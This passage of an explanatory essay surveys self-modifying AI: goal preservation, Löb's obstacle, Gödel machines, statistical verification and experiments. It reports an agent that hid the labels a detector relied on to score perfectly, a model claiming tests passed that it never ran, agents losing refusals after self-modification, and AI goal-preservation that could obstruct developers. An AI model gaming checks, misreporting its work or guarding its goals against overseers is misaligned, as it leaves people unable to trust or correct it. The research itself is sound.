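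These worst-case results show that small errors can ruin a self-modifying agent, but not that they usually will. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can make any modification at any time, that its utility and beliefs don't depend on the modifications themselves, and that no human can step in to correct it. They also assume that it discounts the future at a constant rate and never reaches a final step. They leave open whether an agent that understood its own fallibility would be more reluctant to modify itself.

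The loss also matters only to someone who cares more about the distant future than the agent does. By its own discounted standard, the agent in the example never gave up more than 0.01. But designers may want the system to work well indefinitely and add discounting only to make the calculations manageable. The decline is slower when the agent is more patient. A complete loss takes more than 900 steps with γ at 0.99, but only eight with γ at 0.5.

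### Minds without an explicit goal

Every agent in these theorems has an explicit utility function that it could protect. A human brain doesn't contain one, and as far as anyone can tell, neither does a trained neural network.

Omohundro expected this objection. He accepted that early AI systems might hold their goals in a complicated, implicit form, but he thought they would make them clear and consistent because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying to travel between them until the money ran out. He expected a mind that could edit itself to find and remove such inconsistencies until it behaved like an agent with a single utility function.

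But the tidying changes the mind's preferences, and wanting to preserve its goals doesn't determine how. The traveller can break the circle by dropping any one of the three preferences. Dropping the preference for Chicago over Memphis makes Memphis the favourite, while dropping one of the others makes New York or Chicago the favourite. Each option keeps two of the three original preferences, so the traveller can't choose between them by asking which is most faithful to the originals. A mind with thousands of half-formed and conflicting values would face many such choices, and it could end up with quite strange values without ever acting against its goals.

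People don't guard their values very closely. They go to university, move abroad and have children, knowing that any of these may change what they care about. Some would say they value this kind of growth, but many have probably never thought about it. Recent studies have found that some trained AI models act as though they are trying to keep their values, but a commenter on *Why corrigibility is hard and important* argues that later work casts doubt on whether goal preservation explains this behavior.

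### Whether an AI would hold back

Goal preservation is usually part of the case for worrying about AI, because it suggests that a powerful AI with bad goals won't give them up. Peter Salib, a law professor who posts on the Alignment Forum, thinks it is also a reason to worry less about an intelligence explosion.

The usual view is that an AI able to improve itself probably will, since greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. Yudkowsky and Soares say so in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Salib replies that anyone, human or AI, who builds a more capable AI without a reliable way to give it the right goals risks creating a powerful competitor. If people can't ensure that a smarter machine shares their goals, an AI may be unable to ensure it for its own successor, and then it has the same reason to hold back. A LessWrong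 post, *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, makes a similar argument.

Salib qualified his conclusion on the Lawfare podcast, saying the danger is lower if AIs can recognise the risk of self-improvement before they can improve themselves. An AI that understood the risk only afterwards might already have changed. Salib also writes that he doubts an AI could improve itself until just before its values drifted and then stop, unless it understood its own workings well enough to monitor the relevant parts.

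How much caution this justifies depends on the size of the gain. Suppose a modification would multiply an AI's success at its goals by g, but with probability p the successor would have different goals and do nothing for the old ones. By its present goals, the AI should go ahead if

(1 − p)g > 1

The AI should accept a risk of up to about 9% for a modification that would increase its success by 10%, any risk below 50% for one that would double it, and any risk below 90% for one that would multiply it by ten. Salib's argument is therefore stronger against modest improvements with serious risks than against the large leaps that people fear most.

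A series of such gambles can end badly even if each one is rational. Suppose each modification multiplies an AI's success by 1.5 but carries a 20% risk of losing its original goals. Each step raises the expected result by 20%, so an AI that cares only about its expected result will keep modifying itself. After ten steps, the expected result is about 6.2 times the original, but the original goals have only an 11% chance of having survived. This doesn't contradict Everitt and colleagues' theorem, which assumes that the agent can choose its next policy or utility function exactly. The AI would stop sooner if further success mattered little to it, or if a successor with other goals would work against it, as Salib fears.

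Competition weakens an AI's reasons for holding back from self-improvement. One commenter on the LessWrong post argued that, unless something stops them, agents that improve themselves carelessly can win without being aligned. Suppose an AI that holds back while its rivals improve would achieve only a fifth of what it otherwise could. The 1 in the inequality then becomes 0.2, and the AI should accept a risk of up to 90% to double its success. Salib answers that AIs could collectively resist self-improvement. But they would need a way to catch cheaters, and the companies building AI, which are in a similar position, have mostly kept going.

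Some AIs might not care what happens to their goals. An AI that aimed to fill the universe with intelligence would build smarter successors even if they destroyed it. A commenter in *truepath's Shortform*, a forum thread, raised the possibility of an AI that is largely indifferent to whether its later selves share its aims. A few such AIs could start an intelligence explosion even if all the others were cautious, unless the cautious ones could stop them.

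The problem may also be easier for an AI than for its human designers. The person who answered truepath also suspected that a mind can extend its abilities more safely than build a new kind of mind from scratch. Running on more processors, for example, hardly puts an AI's goals at risk. A simple goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, might also be easier for an AI to pass on than human values. If so, by Salib's argument, an upload has more reason to hold back than the paperclip maker does.

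An AI that chose not to radically modify itself could still be dangerous. A reply to *Does the hardness of AI alignment undermine FOOM?* points out that an AI that can do research on its own may get far enough ahead without such changes. As long as companies decide when to train the next model, an AI's reluctance also makes no difference unless it can persuade or obstruct them.

An AI that could prove its successor shared its goals would have no reason to hold back, because p, the probability that their goals differ, would be zero and any gain would be worth having.

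## Whether an agent can verify its modified self

An agent that wants to keep its values still has to find out whether a planned change would preserve them. Ordinary testing may be good enough for an agent that changes itself once or twice, but an agent that improves itself constantly needs far more reliable checks. If each of a million changes has a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the agent's goals, the chance that the goals survive them all is about 37%. Some researchers therefore turned to mathematical proof, which in principle leaves no such risk.

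### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gave the first full design for a machine that changes itself only when a proof justifies the change. The machine starts with an ordinary program for dealing with its surroundings, a second program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms, which are the assumptions its proofs may use. The axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a utility function u.

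1. The proof searcher writes a candidate program that would rewrite some or all of the machine's code.
2. It looks for a proof, starting from the axioms, that running the candidate now has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search.
3. Until it finds one, it keeps trying other candidates and other proofs, and the original code stays in place.
4. Once it finds one, the machine runs the candidate, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

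The proof must therefore establish that

u(rewrite now) > u(keep searching)

This test is stricter than it looks, because the value of searching on includes every better rewrite the machine might find later. Suppose a rewrite worth 10 is available now, but another hour's search would find one worth 12 and reduce the total payoff by 1. Searching on is then worth 11, so the machine can't prove that it should accept the 10. More generally, Schmidhuber's "global optimality theorem" shows that if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes is worth more than waiting for an alternative.

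The machine doesn't have to calculate either value exactly. If a rewrite would double a routine's speed and take almost no time to carry out, it may be easy to prove the rewrite worthwhile without knowing how much it is worth.

The guarantee is only as good as the axioms and the utility function. Schmidhuber gives the sample axiom that total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input is "11". A machine with that axiom might validly prove that it should keep feeding itself "11", like the chess robot that raises its own count of wins.

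The machine also has to pass up some good rewrites. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system able to express ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and some of those could be statements about which rewrites are useful. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this because, he argues, humans can't do much either when no proof exists. That argument seems too hasty, since programmers improve software every day by trying a change and seeing whether it works, without proving anything.

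A more serious difficulty arises when the rewritten machine will rewrite itself again. Schmidhuber says a proof in favour of one rewrite automatically covers all the later ones it leads to. But the later rewrites will depend on proofs nobody has found yet, so the machine would need some reason to trust them in advance.

### Löb's theorem

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies this difficulty in agents that build agents much like themselves. The paper calls them "tiling" agents because the same design repeats, like tiles on a floor. The simplest version is limited by a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

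Let T be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let φ be any statement in it. Löb's theorem is:

If T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ.

According to Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if this system proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it can already prove, not for every φ, as one might expect of a good system.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Suppose T does prove "if T proves φ, then φ".

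1. Gödel's methods let us construct a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ".
2. If T proved ψ, it would also prove "if T proves ψ, then φ". It could check its own proof of ψ, so it would prove "T proves ψ" as well. Putting the two together, it would prove φ.
3. T is strong enough to follow step 2, so T proves "if T proves ψ, then T proves φ".
4. By our assumption, T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ". So T proves "if T proves ψ, then φ", which is equivalent to ψ.
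5. T therefore proves ψ, and by step 2 it proves φ.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove in T that the action achieves its goal. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule but thinks faster. It can't list the successor's actions in advance, so it needs a general argument. The successor acts only if T proves that the action achieves the goal, and whatever T proves is true, so every action the successor takes will achieve the goal.

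The weak point is "whatever T proves is true". To use it, the agent must prove in T that, for each possible action b, if T proves that b achieves the goal, then b does achieve it. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every possible action achieves the goal, which is false if any of them would fail. So an agent with a reliable system can't approve the successor, even though the successor has the same goal and reasons in the same way. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle.

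The obstacle arises even if the successor has no faults and the change is simple. An agent would face it in approving an exact copy of itself, if its only argument for the copy is that the copy's proofs can be trusted.

### Successors that use weaker systems

An agent can trust the proofs of a system weaker than its own. Call ordinary arithmetic T₀. Let T₁ be T₀ together with the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₃ can approve a successor that reasons in T₂, because T₃ assumes that whatever T₂ proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. The line of trusted successors ends there, because the agent at T₀ can't approve a successor that also reasons in T₀. It can still act, or build simple devices whose behaviour it can work out completely.

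Starting at a higher level only delays the point at which an agent runs out of successors it can trust. An agent at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ can have a million successors, but if it modifies itself a thousand times a day, it will use them up in less than three years. Combining all the finite levels into one system, T_ω, doesn't remove the limit. An agent using T_ω can trust a successor at any finite level, but it has to pick one, and the chain is finite from then on.

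This arrangement also conflicts with the goal of self-improvement, because each successor is supposed to be better than the last but has to reason with fewer assumptions.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, though they say these only partly resolve the puzzle. One method, parametric polymorphism, gives every agent the same system, containing an unspecified number κ. Roughly, an agent has to show that things will go well for κ more steps, and it trusts its successor's proofs for κ − 1. Because κ has no fixed value, no agent has to start with a visibly weaker system than its predecessor, and κ could be as large as anyone likes. But the argument still covers one fewer step with each successor, so the method suits goals limited to a certain number of steps better than goals that must hold forever.

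### The procrastination paradox

An agent that simply assumes its successors' proofs are right can put off its goal forever, as Yudkowsky showed with an example in 2013. Suppose an agent's goal is for someone to press a button, no matter when. On Monday, it considers leaving the job to Tuesday's version of itself. Tuesday's agent will act only if it can prove that somebody will eventually press the button. Monday's agent trusts that proof, so it concludes that the button will get pressed and does nothing. Tuesday's agent reasons about Wednesday's in the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

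Each agent's argument looks valid, but it relies on a later agent, which in turn relies on one later still. Löb's theorem prevents a reliable system from making this mistake.

A deadline removes the paradox. If someone must press the button by Friday, Friday's agent can't pass the job on, so it presses the button. Thursday's agent can then safely leave the job to Friday's, and so on back to Monday. Only four agents have to trust their successors, which is possible with a chain of systems that are each weaker than the last. But most of what people value has no deadline. A mind that wants there to be happy people in the future wants this for every century, so it has no last successor from which to reason backwards.

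### Trusting a mind that one can't predict

An agent cannot work out exactly what a more intelligent successor will do, because if it could, it would already be as intelligent. Similarly, a chess player who could predict all of a much stronger player's moves would be just as strong, but he can be confident that the stronger player will win without predicting any of them. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, in *Vingean Reflection* (2015), call this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. They conclude that a useful theory has to let an agent trust its successors on general grounds. Standard expected utility theory does not, because it requires an agent to weigh each possible choice in detail, including its successors' choices.

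Fallenstein and Soares studied proofs as the best available model of reasoning about something in general terms, though they did not expect real AI systems to rely entirely on proofs. They also described a design that limits how much an agent has to prove. One component, the suggester, proposes actions and supplies a proof that each is acceptable, and a much smaller component, the verifier, checks the proofs. The agent can rewrite the suggester freely because the verifier will still reject invalid proofs. The Löbian obstacle returns only if the agent tries to change the verifier or build a successor without it.

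Another approach is to give up certainty. An agent doesn't need to believe that its successor's conclusions are always true if it can believe that they are probably true, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning in the same way. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved. The probabilities behave like prices in a market, and they have to be good enough that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A reasoner like this learns to trust its future self. Roughly, for a mathematical statement φ,

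P(φ, given that my later probability for φ is at least p) ≥ p

If the reasoner learned that it would later be 90% confident in a conjecture, it would become about 90% confident now. Löb's theorem rules out something close to this self-trust for proofs. But the result holds only in the long run. Early on, the reasoner's probabilities can be almost anything, and self-modifying agents may have to make their most important changes early.

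Trusting a later self's beliefs is also only part of trusting its decisions. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define an agent as trusting a later version of itself if it wouldn't want to change that version when given the chance. They prove some results for agents that follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit to beforehand. Such an agent has less reason than most to edit itself. In the earlier example of deterrence, an agent gave itself a desire for revenge so that its threats would be believable. An updateless agent wouldn't need that desire, because it would carry out a threat if committing to it had been worthwhile.

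In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy at the start, covering every situation it might meet. Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that the world is "fair", meaning that the agent's results depend on what it does and not on how its mind works. The theorem is simple but not very helpful, because an agent that has already decided everything never has to trust a later self to think.

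The other version makes each decision when it comes up, which is more realistic but can lead to worse outcomes. Suppose an agent has to choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory wiped in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for pressing one of each. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it will press red on this one too and end up with $5. It would do better to turn itself into an agent that makes both choices together.

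Demski and colleagues have to assume that such problems don't arise. They also assume that the agent knows what decision rule it will follow later, and that each modification can change only one later choice and can't set off further modifications. Their most demanding assumption is that the agent either estimates the value of its later choice as accurately as if it knew what the choice would be, or overestimates it. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that this assumption almost violates the Vingean principle. Under these assumptions, an agent that decides as it goes never strictly prefers to modify itself.

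*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the most demanding assumption. If the agent's estimate of its later choice can be too low by up to ε, a modification can look better than the best alternative by at most ε, because nothing else in the proof enlarges the error. This bound applies to a single decision. An agent that makes thousands of decisions can go wrong at each one, as Tětek and colleagues found with agents that choose slightly less than perfectly.

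These theorems also give only the conditions under which an agent has no reason to replace its way of making decisions. A self-improving agent needs to check particular pieces of new code, and the theorems don't provide a method for this. Demski and colleagues describe them as sketches that are still far from offering practical advice.

### Testing each change

AI developers rarely prove anything about their systems, but they test them constantly. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test. The system proposes a change, commits to exactly what it will test, and compares the new version with the old one on fresh data. It adopts the change only if the evidence is strong enough.

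Repeated testing creates an obvious problem. If a test wrongly approves a useless change 5% of the time, a system that tests 100 useless changes will probably adopt about five of them. Wu and colleagues therefore set a limit, δ, on the probability of ever adopting a change that isn't an improvement, and divide it among all the tests. One way is to give test number k an error rate of

αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

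If δ is 5%, the first test is allowed an error rate of 2.5%, the second 0.83%, the third 0.42%, and so on. These rates never add up to more than 5%, however many tests the system runs.

The drawback is that later changes need more evidence. For one simple test, Wu and colleagues give a formula for a number of comparisons that is always enough. The table applies it to a system whose score runs from 0 to 1 and which should have at least a 90% chance of accepting a real improvement.

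| Test | Error rate allowed | Comparisons for a gain of 0.1 | Comparisons for a gain of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 2,400 | 236,000 |
| 10th | 0.045% | 3,700 | 368,000 |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 5,000 | 503,000 |

The system needs only about twice as much evidence at the hundredth test as at the first. The size of the gain matters much more, since confirming a gain a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many comparisons. Better tests reduce that number, but confirming a small improvement always takes many comparisons.

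Wu and colleagues tried the method on a program that estimates integrals and can adjust how finely it divides them. A version that judged changes on only eight examples made at least one unhelpful change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The statistical Gödel machine made no such mistakes and solved slightly more problems, 77.7% against 75.8%, but used about nine times as many comparisons. A simpler method that allowed each test a 5% error rate also made no such mistakes, and it used fewer comparisons than the statistical Gödel machine.

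In simulations with noisier evidence, the statistical Gödel machine made fewer mistakes than the simpler method. It adopted a useless or harmful change in at most 0.2% of runs, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% for the simpler method. But nearly all the mistakes it avoided were changes that made no difference, and it finished with lower scores because it rejected more useful changes. If higher scores are the only goal, the simpler method is better. The extra caution might be worthwhile for a system that could lose irreplaceable values, if a test could detect that loss.

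They also trained an image classifier and put it through two rounds of changes. In the first, the new version corrected 3,941 of the old version's errors on 25,000 images and introduced 954 new ones, so the system adopted it. In the second, the new version corrected 401 errors and introduced 405, so the system kept its current version, though an earlier check had suggested a small gain. The procedure can therefore run on a real learning system, but two rounds are too few to show how often it makes mistakes.

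The guarantee has limits that matter for values. It concerns an average score, and a change can improve the average while making a rare disaster possible. If a change causes a disaster in one case in a million, 25,000 tests have only about a 2.5% chance of including one. The guarantee also requires the test cases to represent the situations the score is meant to cover, and a mind that becomes much more capable will probably get into situations that its earlier self never met. Biswa Sengupta's SEA (2026), which builds on this system, does not prove that such a process stays safe when the agent's changes alter the situations it faces.

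Finally, the modified system must not be able to alter the tests, the data or the record of how much risk it has used up. Wu and colleagues put these in a protected layer of their statistical Gödel machine, much like the fixed verifier of Fallenstein and Soares. The original Gödel machine, by contrast, may rewrite its proof searcher.

### Keeping the ability to learn

A change can also raise an agent's current score while making it worse at learning later. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, call this conflict the "utility-learning tension". Their example is an agent that sorts points on a line into two groups by fitting a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d can sort any d + 1 points in every possible way. With 100 examples and a polynomial of degree 99, the agent can therefore fit all the examples perfectly even if their labels came from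 coin flips. A perfect fit is then no evidence that it will sort new points correctly. If the agent raises the degree whenever that improves the fit, its score rises at every step, even though it may be getting worse at learning.

Mathematicians measure this flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a set of rules can sort in every possible way. Wang and colleagues consider all the rules an agent might use after any series of modifications it would choose to make. Their main theorem is that the agent is guaranteed to learn from enough examples, whatever their source, if and only if this collection of rules has a finite VC dimension.

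Limiting each version of the agent separately isn't enough. An agent's versions might each contain only one fixed rule for sorting examples, which makes each version as simple as possible. But if the agent can switch to any rule, its versions together include every possible way of sorting the examples.

Wang and colleagues propose two checks on every modification. The new version must beat the old one by a set margin on separate data, and it must stay within a limit on flexibility that the designers set beforehand. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the agent's real error rate by at least the margin. This also limits the number of changes. If each change must cut the error rate by at least one percentage point, an agent that starts at 30% and could at best reach 10% can make no more than 20 changes.

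The theorem assumes that examples come independently from one unchanging source. It also concerns guarantees that hold for every possible source, but an agent without such a guarantee may still learn well from the sources it meets. Large neural networks can memorise random labels, yet they often do well on new examples. The theorem is therefore better evidence that self-modification can destroy a guarantee than that it usually ruins learning.

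People correct AI systems, including their values, largely by teaching them. According to *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), an agent that edits itself for short-term gains could become so hard to teach that later corrections have little effect. Even if its values stayed the same, its designers would have lost their main way of fixing them.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might have a reason to weaken the two checks, since they block changes it wants to make. Somebody has to protect the checks, or the agent has to apply an equally strict check to any change in them. Wang and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem. The Löbian obstacle creates the same problem for proofs, though here the designers can forbid the agent to change the checks. That ban may be good enough for a system that improves its skills under supervision, but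 it is less reassuring for one that can build a new system without the checks.

### Whether undecidability rules out verification

Some people argue that verifying a self-modified mind is impossible in principle. They cite Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It covers any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. No general method can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has such a property. "Never harms anyone" might seem to be a property of this kind.

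An agent only has to check the successor it is considering, not every possible program, and it can choose a successor that is easy to check. Programmers already design some software to make it easier to verify. They have proved that seL4, an operating system kernel with fewer than 10,000 lines of code, meets its specification. They wrote the code with the proof in mind, and the work still took years.

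An agent can also refuse any change it can't verify. Checking a finished proof is mechanical and always ends, though the search for one may not. The agent will reject some safe changes, and the main question is how many. Schmidhuber adds that Rice's theorem covers infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine meets a limited number of events in its lifetime.

That last reply is weaker than it sounds, because checking every state of a finite machine is possible in principle but rarely in practice. A machine with just 300 bits of memory has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Only a well-chosen design makes the proof short enough to find. Undecidability doesn't rule out safe self-modification, but it means that an agent can't let its successors become arbitrarily complicated and expect to verify them afterwards.

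### What the proof would be about

A valid proof could still establish the wrong property. Everitt and colleagues write that protection against self-modification is "of little consolation if the original utility function is bad". Nobody can define a good outcome precisely enough for a proof. The sample axiom about the input "11" is precise, but it isn't what anyone wants from a machine. "People flourish" is closer to what people want, but no one knows how to turn it into a formula.

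This objection matters more to the designers than to the agent. An agent with an exact utility function only has to show that its successor has the same function and will act on it. It doesn't need to know whether the function is good.

Proofs may still be useful for narrower purposes. Without defining what is good, designers could prove that a successor never writes to a certain part of its memory, or never runs code without a valid signature. But the successor might meet every such requirement and still do great harm by permitted means, such as persuading someone to remove the restrictions. Every proof about software also depends on a description of the hardware, and a proof about outcomes depends on a description of the world, which will contain mistakes.

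### Trained networks and brains

A trained neural network seems to have neither the readable design nor the explicit goal assumed so far. Researchers can prove some limited facts about networks, such as that a particular small change to an image won't alter how a network classifies it. But to prove that a network will pursue the same goals after a modification, they would first have to find out what its goals are.

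Designers could write a small, checkable verifier for answers that a network suggests. This works when a computer can recognise an acceptable answer, as in mathematics, where the network can supply a proof with each result. It works much less well for business advice or a political plan, because the verifier would need a formal definition of good advice. For most of what people want from AI, developers can only run tests, and a network that behaves well in tests may behave differently elsewhere.

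Living brains are even harder to check, because doctors can't test a modification on thousands of copies of a patient, as they could with an upload. At one minute each, the 236,000 comparisons needed to confirm a gain of 0.01 would take each version of the upload about 164 days of subjective time, or much less clock time if many fast copies shared the tests. But this only works if someone can score the results, and unlike a memory test, a test of whether someone is still as kind as she was has no right answers. The unmodified original might be the best judge of that, at least for as long as she could understand what her successor was doing and why.

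## What AI systems that modify themselves have done

Nobody can prove much about a trained neural network, so the self-modifying AI systems people have built rely on tests. Most rewrite only the program around their network, but a few also retrain the network.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own program. It began as a deliberately simple agent with one tool for running commands and another that could only view or overwrite whole files. Its underlying language model, usually Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not change. The system kept an archive of working versions and tried to add a new one each round.

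1. It picks a parent from the archive. High scores and few offspring make a version more likely to become a parent, but every version has some chance.
2. A fixed procedure uses the parent's test logs to propose one new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The new version attempts 10 programming tasks, then more if it does well. It enters the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

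After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test in which agents make changes to real software, up from 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. With 200 tasks, chance would typically move a score near 50% by three or four points, so these gains are too large to be luck.

The changes were the sort a human engineer might make. Later versions could edit a few lines without overwriting the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and had a network choose the best one.

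Two comparison runs show that the design mattered. In one, the original agent made every edit, so improvements to later versions didn't help with further edits, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, the system kept only its latest working version, and a single bad edit made all later progress harder. A system that accepted only improvements would have discarded two ancestors of the winning agent on SWE-bench, because they scored lower than their parents.

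The machine became more competent without any change to its network or whatever values the network holds. The evolved program also worked with other networks. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of the SWE-bench tasks with the original program and 59.5% with the evolved one.

### A higher score without a repair

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the system a fault to fix. When a conversation grew very long, Claude sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text without running the command. In one log it reported that six software tests had passed, although it had run none of them.

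To detect this, the agent's program attached special labels to the record of every real use of a tool. If the labels appeared in Claude's own text, Claude was imitating tool use. A version could earn up to one point for avoiding this and another for using tools in every call.

One version scored 1.67 out of 2 by making real improvements. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications, without fixing the fault. It had stopped writing the labels, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the detector could no longer find the fault.

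The agent may not have meant to cheat. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detection code from it, and a comment in the edited program describes the change as a switch to a more structured format. But the scoring rewarded the edit either way. This kind of cheating was more common when the agent could see the detection code.

The researchers caught the change, although it received a perfect automatic score. The agent could defeat the test because it could edit the code that wrote the labels the test used. A protected layer like the one in Wu and colleagues' statistical Gödel machine would have to cover both the test and the records it relies on.

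### Successors to the machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit the procedure that proposed its changes. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this restriction by putting the part that does the task and the part that modifies the agent into one editable program. The network and the tests stayed fixed, as did the rule for choosing parents in the main experiments.

The new system did about as well at coding as the original Darwin Gödel Machine, rising from 8.4% to 26.7% on Polyglot. The two differed more in other fields. When the task was to predict which research papers a conference would accept, the new system's median score over five runs rose from 0 to 0.71. The original stayed at 0 because its procedure for proposing changes suited only coding. A version of the original that the researchers adapted to the task by hand reached 0.59, though with so few runs the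 difference from 0.71 could be chance.

The starting score of zero is a little misleading. The first agent failed because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so some of the improvement was just learning the right format.

The result of a robot test is harder to explain this way. The agents learned to write reward formulas that would train a simulated four-legged robot to walk forward. Then, without further practice, they had to write a formula that would train it to get its body as high as possible. The new system's agents almost always found formulas that made the robot jump, while the hand-adapted version's agents often found ones that only made it stand tall.

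The system also got better at improving agents. Some versions gave themselves a lasting memory and kept track of which changes had worked. When the researchers moved these versions to an unfamiliar task, grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems, the versions produced much better agents within 50 rounds, while the original agent produced almost no improvement in as many rounds. This is some evidence of the feedback that recursive self-improvement needs, although here too the starting agent scored zero because of its answer format.

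Other successors mostly change how the search works. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine scores a version by the whole family of agents descended from it, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools in the middle of a task. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) mentions a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew this family score exactly could imitate a Gödel machine, though in practice the system has to estimate the score. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues let an agent learn from several tasks at once, or from how an agent in another family handled the same task. They support the method with a proof and a simulation. Both assume that the effects of separate changes simply add together, which Yudkowsky argued is often untrue of changes to brains.

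### Losing caution

These projects set out to make agents more capable. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied how an agent's changes to itself affect its safety. They tested agents that changed their own network, memory, tools or workflow (the order in which an agent carries out the steps of a task).

In the memory test, an agent built on the network Qwen3-Coder worked through ordinary programming problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies. In the workflow test, a system rearranged its own steps over 20 rounds to score better on coding problems. Both were then asked for harmful code, such as malware. The last column shows the effect of adding a written instruction, which told the first system to treat its memories only as references and the second system to pay attention to safety.

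| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Harmful requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests that succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The new workflow made the system less safe, although it looked harmless. It produced three answers and chose the best, but it tended to choose detailed answers, and the most detailed piece of malware is usually the most dangerous. The same network did every step, so this happened without any change in the network's values.

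The memory result is also weak evidence about values. The network's settings stayed the same, and the agent had refused nearly every request when its memory was empty. A memory full of coding advice may have made each request look like another programming job. Writing notes is closer to learning than to self-modification, but the decline in refusals still matters for safety because an agent in use would keep its memory.

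Shao and colleagues also tested "deployment-time reward hacking", in which an agent learns a shortcut from past successes. They wrote 40 histories in which some action had usually gone well, then gave agents a case where the same action would do harm. A medical agent whose reassuring advice had worked before told a gunshot victim to breathe deeply. Several leading models took the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases, and none did so without the histories. The histories were designed to tempt the agents, so the figure doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

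In a longer simulation, a customer service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds. It then gave a customer an undeserved refund, received a high rating and began to give refunds too freely. A 40-round test would not have revealed the problem.

The tool experiments didn't measure how safely the networks behaved before the change, so they are better evidence of carelessness than of decline. Eight networks wrote tools for one task and reused them in a riskier one, and on average the result was unsafe in 65.5% of cases. In another test, agents had to decide whether to adopt public software in which the researchers had hidden malicious code. The best network refused the software only 7.3% of the time, but this rose to 69% when the researchers told it to check for danger. It could evidently recognise many of the threats but didn't look for them without being told to.

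Changes to the network itself are the most relevant to the second premise. Some models in the study trained themselves by inventing coding problems and solving them. They became steadily less safe over 200 training steps, although their practice material contained nothing openly harmful. An agent that operates a computer began to carry out harmful instructions it had previously refused. It also started clicking on fraudulent websites it had once avoided. A greater willingness to cause harm wouldn't explain those clicks, which suggests that the agent had lost its earlier caution. Clearing the memory can't undo a change like this. Further safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate.

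In all these cases, the researchers noticed the decline because they ran separate safety tests. The agents were learning from feedback about whether they had completed their tasks, and that feedback did not show the decline.

### Learning that rules don't pay

Rewards from experience may also lead an agent to give up a habit its designers wanted. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) changed only the record of past actions and rewards that an agent sees before it acts.

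In one experiment, agents could use a coding tool on mathematics problems or reason without it. They lost 0.5 more units if they used the tool, and earned 1.2 units for a correct answer on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool was worth using only if it raised the chance of success by more than 42 percentage points on an easy problem or 10 on a hard one. The researchers let the agents solve up to five easy problems and then gave them hard ones.

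After five easy problems, a model that had been rewarded in training for using the tool reduced its tool use on hard problems from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. Without that training, the same model's tool use fell from 45.2% to 24.8% and its accuracy from 54.8% to 50.3%. Accuracy fluctuated (a third version's fell to 43.3% after two easy problems and recovered to 52.2% after three), but tool use clearly declined.

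Han and colleagues call this a loss of alignment, which seems too strong. The agents were presumably still trying to answer correctly, but they showed poor judgement in drawing a bad lesson from easy problems, as people also do.

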